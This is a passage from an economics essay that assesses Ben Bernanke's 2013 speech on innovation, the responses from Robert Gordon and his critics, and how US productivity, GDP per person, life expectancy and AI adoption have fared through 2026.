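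Mackenzie also doubted that clean energy, especially wave power, belonged in the same list as robotics and communications. Energy changes more slowly because it needs expensive infrastructure and because existing power stations and grids make it costly to switch to other sources. Bernanke had mentioned all these fields in one sentence, but he called them "promising" and did not suggest that they would advance at the same speed. He could have cited solar panels, the best counterexample to her argument, since she herself compared their pace of improvement to Moore's Law.

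She did not raise a further difficulty. A factory runs no better on electricity from wind than on electricity from coal, so clean energy can prevent a great deal of harm and still add little to measured output per hour, unless it also becomes cheaper.

Mackenzie ended by suggesting that the graduates' prospects might depend on "just where they end up" in a future of rapid innovation. She compared technology to natural resources, which can leave a country no better off. Bernanke said nothing about who would receive the gains. Mackenzie allowed that it was a short speech to young people and that optimism was hard to fault, but the omission was more serious than her light tone suggested, because Gordon deducted almost as much from his growth forecast for rising inequality as for slower innovation.

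### Could optimism feed a bubble?

A Reuters columnist was less forgiving in a piece that the South China Morning Post ran as *Ben Bernanke's misplaced faith in innovation*. The columnist hoped, for the sake of Bernanke's mental health, that he believed what he had said, and for the sake of the economy, that he would not act on it. The columnist wrote that "hazy faith" in explosive growth from technologies nobody had yet imagined had led to stock market bubbles before, and found such faith "a tad scary" in the person who sets monetary policy.

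Nine days before the speech, Krugman (2013) wrote in *Bernanke, Blower of Bubbles?* that there was a lot of talk about bubbles, much of it about bonds. He said people should weigh such claims carefully instead of dismissing them.

Some arithmetic shows how the columnist's mechanism could work. Suppose an investor wants a return of 6 percent a year and expects a company's dividends to grow by 2 percent a year forever. The investor will pay 1/(0.06 − 0.02) = 25 times next year's dividend. If the investor comes to expect growth of 2.6 percent, the price rises by 18 percent, to about 29 times the dividend. The extra 0.6 percentage points equals Gordon's deduction for slower innovation, so abandoning that part of his forecast entirely would justify a noticeable rise in share prices, but not a bubble. A bubble requires much more optimistic expectations, or buyers who count on selling to someone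 else at a higher price.

Bernanke expressed no such hopes. He gave no growth figure, did not mention share prices, and, as the columnist acknowledged, spoke of growth "measured in decades". He had already said in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2011) that he was more optimistic about the long run than people who feared a prolonged stagnation. It is also unclear how such optimism would affect policy. Faster productivity growth holds down costs, an argument for low interest rates, but it also raises the return on investment, an argument for higher ones.

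The columnist's claims about the past were better supported. Labour productivity grew quickly during the internet boom of 1996 to 2004, but technology shares crashed in the middle of it, because investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much for it. Investors were also ready to use the speech as the columnist feared. InvestSMART's *Of Bernanke, robots and innovation* (2013), an Australian investment column published three days after the speech, cited Bernanke's early-days argument in discussing whether shares would keep rising, and contrasted "bubble hunters" with long-term investors who understood technology.

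After Bernanke left the Fed, a writer for the Mises Institute, which promotes the free-market Austrian school of economics, attacked him on different grounds. Mises Daily's *Will the Fed Let Innovation Work Its Magic?* credited him with foreseeing a "fourth wave" of innovation, although he described only three. It argued that innovation should lower prices and that the Fed cancels this benefit by aiming for 2 percent annual inflation. American prices fell by 1.2 percent a year between 1870 and 1896 while real wages rose, but median household income barely changed between 1980 and 2012.

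The comparison does not show that inflation was to blame. Inflation raises dollar wages as well as prices, so it need not cancel workers' gains from higher productivity. The writer also reported that labour productivity rose by about 50 percent over the later period. If output per hour rose that much and the typical household's income did not, most of the gains went to other people. That is Gordon's inequality headwind, and it has no obvious connection with the Fed's inflation target.

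### How Bernanke became one of the optimists

Within about a year, journalists were mentioning the speech in accounts of a debate between other people. In July 2013 New York magazine published a profile of Gordon by Benjamin Wallace-Wells, which the investment writer John Mauldin reprinted with his own introduction (Mauldin (2013), in *The Blip*). Wallace-Wells said in one clause that Bernanke had considered the implications of Gordon's paper, but did not say what Bernanke had concluded. He used the speech, along with an admiring note from the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, to show that important people were reading Gordon.

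Wallace-Wells chose Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as Gordon's opponent. The two had debated earlier that year at the TED conference in Long Beach, California. Gordon described the poverty of life around 1900 and went through his headwinds, knowing that an audience optimistic about the future would not like it. Brynjolfsson got a laugh when he began his reply with "Growth is not dead."

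Brynjolfsson's main evidence was that factories saw no increase in productivity for 30 years after they switched to electricity, because people needed time to learn how to use it. This historical case supports Bernanke's early-days argument. Brynjolfsson added that a child's PlayStation was more powerful than a military supercomputer of 1996, and that IBM's Watson, the program that had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was starting to be used in call centres, finance and law.

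Brynjolfsson was less cheerful when Wallace-Wells called him later. He said that about 65 percent of American workers had jobs that consisted mainly of processing information, which machines were well suited to do. He hoped that people could learn to work alongside the machines but had not yet seen it happen on a large scale. Bernanke told the graduates that they would have to "reinvent" themselves many times, but he did not mention that some of them might fail to do so.

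The profile also included economists in neither camp, such as Daniel Sichel of Wellesley College. He and his colleagues had worked out that US growth could return to its historical rate if microprocessors improved faster and computers were adopted more quickly in education and health care, the sector on which Bernanke had placed most of his hopes. But Sichel's own median growth forecast was not much higher than Gordon's. He could agree with Bernanke that faster growth was possible but disagree about how likely it was, a distinction missing from the headlines about the speech.

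By 2014 other writers were stating Bernanke's position more clearly. In March, *Blogs review* (2014), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, repeated a blogger's passing remark that he had argued for a "more optimistic interpretation" of long-run prospects, which is a fair description. In June, Aeppel's Wall Street Journal article *Northwestern University Colleagues Have Opposing Views of 21st Century Economy* (2014) presented the debate as a quarrel between Gordon and Joel Mokyr, his colleague of four decades. The newspaper ran the article on its front page the next day as *Has All the Important Stuff Already Been Invented?* (2014).

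Aeppel wrote that "other experts side with Mr. Mokyr". He cited the economist Timothy Taylor, who said that people had been making Gordon's argument for 150 years, and Bernanke, quoting his unhedged sentence about the capacity to innovate. Two days later Physics Today's *Wall Street Journal* (2014), a commentary on the article, listed Bernanke among the experts "who agree with Mokyr".

Bernanke and Mokyr agreed only in part. Mokyr told Aeppel that innovation was "getting faster and faster", which Bernanke had not claimed, and Bernanke did not cite Mokyr in the speech or its footnotes. Both believed that people have always predicted the end of progress and have always been wrong, but Mokyr was more careful with the history. In *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, Mokyr (2013) pointed out that the most famous such prediction, a US patent commissioner's supposed remark in 1899 that everything had already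 been invented, is a misattribution. The commissioner had written that the coming century would make all earlier inventions look insignificant.

Gordon seems never to have commented publicly on the speech. Wallace-Wells and Aeppel both interviewed him at length, but neither quoted him on it. Over lunch, he did dismiss Mokyr's claim about faster innovation, asking what the evidence was and answering, "There isn't any."

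## What the US record since 2013 shows

Gordon's forecast covers the 25 to 40 years after 2007, so nobody can fully test it before 2032. He expected labour productivity in the whole economy to grow by 1.3 percent a year over that period, and output per person by 0.9 percent. Bernanke gave neither a rate nor a date, so no growth figure can prove him wrong. The record since 2013 can still show whether growth has picked up, as his arguments implied it might, and how the technologies he named have developed.

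### Recoveries and good years

Gordon was forecasting potential output, which is what the economy can produce at normal levels of employment. In 2013 actual output was still well below potential. Output can grow quickly without any new invention when idle workers find jobs, so Gordon wrote that real GDP could rise by 3 percent or more for several years without contradicting his forecast. His long-run forecast for total GDP growth was about 1.5 percent a year, the sum of 0.9 for output per person and a little over 0.6 for population.

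The pandemic is a more recent example of how the starting year can distort growth rates. Motahar (2025), in *U.S. Economic Growth*, a table of official data, gives GDP growth of 3.1 percent a year for 2021 to 2025, but that period begins with the rebound from the 2020 slump. Measured from 2019, growth is 2.4 percent a year, according to the annual series *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDP) for United States* in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

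This defence works better for Gordon's forecast of output per person than for his forecast of productivity. He argued in 2014 that productivity growth had had no regular relationship with the business cycle since the mid-1980s, so he rejected the recession as an explanation for the weak productivity figures of 2004 to 2013. By the same reasoning, he could not attribute faster productivity growth to a recovery.

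One good year is also weak evidence for Bernanke's view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (BLS 2026) shows output per hour in the business sector falling at an annual rate of 1.0 percent in early 2025, rising at 5.2 percent that summer and slowing to 0.6 percent growth in early 2026. The estimates are also revised. In March 2026 BLS (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised its estimate of average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Even a long run of good years can end, as the internet boom did after eight years.

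### Growth since 2007 and since 2013

Real GDP per person, in 2017 dollars, rose from about $56,300 in 2013, the year of Bernanke's speech, to about $69,700 in 2025. Over that period, real GDP grew from $17,812 billion to $23,850 billion, and the population grew from 316.1 million to about 342 million.

2013: $17,812 billion ÷ 316.1 million = $56,350 per person

2025: $23,850 billion ÷ 342 million = $69,740 per person

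Annual growth: (69,740 ÷ 56,350)^(1/12) − 1 = 1.8 percent

Growth has stayed near that rate. FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026) shows a rise of 1.8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That figure dates from October, when the first estimate had GDP growing at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that estimate to 4.3 percent, which would bring growth in output per person over the year to about 2.0 percent.

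The table compares these results with Gordon's rates. The productivity figures for nonfarm business come from the BLS, and the latest quarter's figure is as reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Gordon made no forecast for that sector alone.

| Measure | Period | Growth (percent a year) | Gordon's forecast | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 2007 to 2025 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
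| Output per person | 2013 to 2025 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Output per hour, whole economy | 2006 to 2016 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 | none | 2.1 |
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.2 | none | 2.1 |

Gordon's forecast looks much better when growth is measured from 2007 than from 2013. Over the 18 years to 2025, output per person rose by about 24 percent. His forecast implied 17 or 18 percent, and the old 2.0 percent rate would have produced 43 percent. Growth measured from 2013 was nearly back to the old rate.

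Measuring from 2007 is fairer to Gordon, because his forecast began then, when the economy was near a peak. But recovery from the recession cannot explain all of the difference. If output was 5 percent below potential in 2013 and had fully caught up by 2025, closing the gap would have added about 0.4 points a year to growth. That would leave growth of roughly 1.4 percent a year, still about 50 percent higher than Gordon expected.

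Productivity is harder to compare because the figures cover only nonfarm business, which produces about 76 percent of GDP and excludes government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms. The last two rows of the table together give average productivity growth in this sector of about 1.75 percent a year since 2007. If productivity in the rest of the economy had not grown at all, the rate for the whole economy would be about 0.76 × 1.75 = 1.3 percent, which matches Gordon's figure. If it had grown equally fast, the rate would be 1.75 percent. The actual rate is probably between the two, so Gordon was either about right or somewhat too low.

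Gordon's forecast began to fail after 2019. The same rough method gives between 1.1 and 1.5 percent a year for the 12 years before the pandemic, a range centered on Gordon's 1.3, and between 1.7 and 2.2 percent since then. For a while the economy did worse than he had predicted, and in 2018 the evidence clearly favored his side of the dispute. His paper that year put productivity growth in the whole economy at 0.97 percent a year from 2006 to 2016, and growth in output per person aged 16 and over at only 0.35 percent.

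Manufacturing contributed little to the later improvement. Output per hour in factories grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 0.5 percent from 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 2.1 percent since 1987. Neither Gordon nor the optimists he was answering in 2013 had expected factory productivity to grow so slowly. Productivity must have sped up mainly in the rest of the business sector, which is mostly services, where Bernanke thought computers could still raise productivity the most.

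Innovation did not necessarily cause the improvement. BLS lists technology, capital investment, management and workers' skill among the things that affect output per hour. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour, skill or capital cannot explain, would be a closer test of Bernanke's argument.

Pay has not kept up with productivity either. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that increase in output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Real hourly compensation rose by only 1.0 percent over the same year, and workers' share of the sector's output was 53.0 percent, the lowest for any quarter since 1947 according to the release that Times of Oman reported. These figures include executives' pay, so they do not measure the bottom 99 percent separately. But they suggest that Gordon was right to treat the division of income as a separate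 problem that faster productivity growth would not necessarily solve.

### The technologies Bernanke named

Bernanke hoped that medical advances would bring another jump in life expectancy, but so far they have not. The National Center for Health Statistics put US life expectancy at birth at 78.8 years in 2013, a little above the 78 in Bernanke's speech. It fell to 76.4 in 2021, after Covid-19 and a rise in drug overdoses, and recovered to a record 79.0 in 2024, only 0.2 years higher than in 2013. At the average pace of the half-century before the speech, it would have risen by nearly two years over that period.

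Medical technology is probably not the main reason. Gordon's 2018 paper shows that in 1961 Americans lived slightly longer than people in western Europe and Japan. By 2015 their life expectancy was 4.0 years below the average for western Europe, Canada and Japan, where doctors use much the same drugs and machines. The differences within the United States are larger. A 50-year-old man in the poorest fifth of the population could expect to live another 26.6 years if he was born in 1930, and 26.1 if he was born in 1960. In the richest fifth, the figure rose from 31.7 to 38.8.

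Gordon drew on work by the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who found that the death rate of white Americans aged 50 to 54 with no more than a high school education rose by 1.6 percent a year between 1999 and 2015. In ten European countries, the death rate at those ages fell by 2.1 percent a year. Case and Deaton emphasised deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. A country can therefore have excellent medical research and poor life expectancy, so average American life expectancy is a bad test of whether medicine is still advancing.

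The separate medical technologies have done better, though mostly on a small scale. Electronic health records have spread much more widely. According to the US health department, 28 percent of hospitals had a certified system in 2011 and 96 percent had one in 2021. The savings that optimists expected are hard to find. Health care took about 18 percent of GDP in 2024, slightly more than in 2013, though spending might have risen further without the records.

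A randomised trial provides good evidence that AI can improve diagnosis. Researchers in Sweden assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. They reported in 2025 that radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. These gains are for one kind of scan, and their effect on national health or output depends on how many clinics adopt such systems and what they do with the time they save.

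Genetic medicine has produced treatments that Collins could only hope for in 2010. US regulators approved the first therapy based on CRISPR gene editing in December 2023, for sickle cell disease, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing therapy designed for his mutation. Such treatments can change a patient's life as much as anything Bernanke described in his speech. But the sickle cell treatment costs over $2 million per patient, and the disease affects only about 100,000 Americans, so even curing all of them would barely change average life expectancy.

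Solar power and electric cars have spread faster than one would expect from Mackenzie's doubts about clean energy. Solar panels produced well under 1 percent of American electricity in 2013 and about 7 percent in 2024. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide in 2024 but only about a tenth in the United States. GDP includes little of the environmental benefit.

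### What Bernanke and Gordon said later

Bernanke's forecasting record gives some reason for caution. In 2006, his first year as Fed chairman, he expected strong productivity growth to continue. It slowed, and Gordon calculated a rate of 0.97 percent a year for the decade starting in 2006.

After leaving the Fed, Bernanke took up the subject he had left to a footnote. In June 2017 he gave a speech called *When Growth Is Not Enough* at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. He described stagnant earnings for typical American workers, declining mobility and the troubles of distressed communities, and argued that policymakers had done too little about them. He did not withdraw his optimism about technology, but he now said that growth could leave many people behind, which is close to what Gordon had meant by the inequality headwind.

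Gordon held to his view of technology. In 2018 he described the effect of robots and AI as "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", because they were replacing workers slowly and in only a minority of industries. He also extended his concern from productivity to total GDP, arguing that slower growth leaves a country with less money for schools, infrastructure and pensions. Growth in hours worked had slowed even more than productivity growth. The share of adults in the labour force fell from 66.0 percent in 2007 to 62.8 percent in 2015 to 2017, and he attributed most of the drop to ageing, as baby boomers reached retirement, which better computers would not have prevented.

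Gordon has bet on his view of productivity against Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who had debated him at TED. According to Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog post *The coming productivity growth* (2021), Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stakes are $400, though Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

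Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the bet. Growth of 1.8 percent a year for ten years would raise output per hour by 19.5 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, it had already risen by about 15.8 percent from the last quarter of 2019, one quarter before the bet begins. It needs to rise by another 3.2 percent in the remaining three and a quarter years, or about 1.0 percent a year. For Gordon to win, growth must be slower than that, and so slower than the 1.5 percent a year of 2007 to 2019, the period that seemed to prove him right. Brynjolfsson's co-author Andrew McAfee noted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory.

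Gordon could lose the bet without being wrong about the longer period. If productivity growth in nonfarm business averages 1.8 percent in the 2020s, the average since 2007 will be only about 1.6 percent, and his forecast of 1.3 percent for the whole economy could still be about right. The outcome of the bet also won't show what caused the growth. Gordon accepted that the pandemic would raise productivity slightly by pushing firms to digitise and reorganise work, and chatbots like ChatGPT did not reach the public until almost three years into the decade.

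### AI and the capacity to innovate

A large productivity gain in one workplace can add little to national growth. Brynjolfsson's own research found that customer service agents who started using a language model became as much as 34 percent more productive. If workers who gained that much produced 2 percent of national output, total output would rise once, by about 0.7 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, compared with the 0.6 points Gordon deducted for slower innovation. To restore the old rate of growth, AI has to raise productivity in a great many jobs or keep improving.

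Building AI can also raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using it. The economist James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was contributing a lot to growth, but less on net because much of the equipment was imported. Fast growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI has already made the economy more efficient. In a paper published by the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Chad Syverson still left open whether AI would bring an acceleration like those that followed electricity and the computer, and how long one would last.

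Bernanke's claim that humanity's capacity to innovate is growing has stronger support. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations, and they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Bernanke had mentioned AI only as an aid to diagnosis, so this also supports his warning that people rarely foresee how an invention will be used.

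Bernanke had cited a 2013 paper on productivity that Martin Baily co-wrote. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) later found "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, and an invention in the method of inventing. They concluded that its adoption would speed up labour productivity growth.

An invention that improves research could change the calculation behind Bernanke's third argument. Bloom and colleagues found that research needed ever more people to keep growth steady. If AI does enough of the research, ideas could multiply much faster than the number of scientists. But new drugs still have to go through years of trials, and new power stations still have to be built, so the parts of research and production that AI cannot speed up may limit how fast the rest can proceed.
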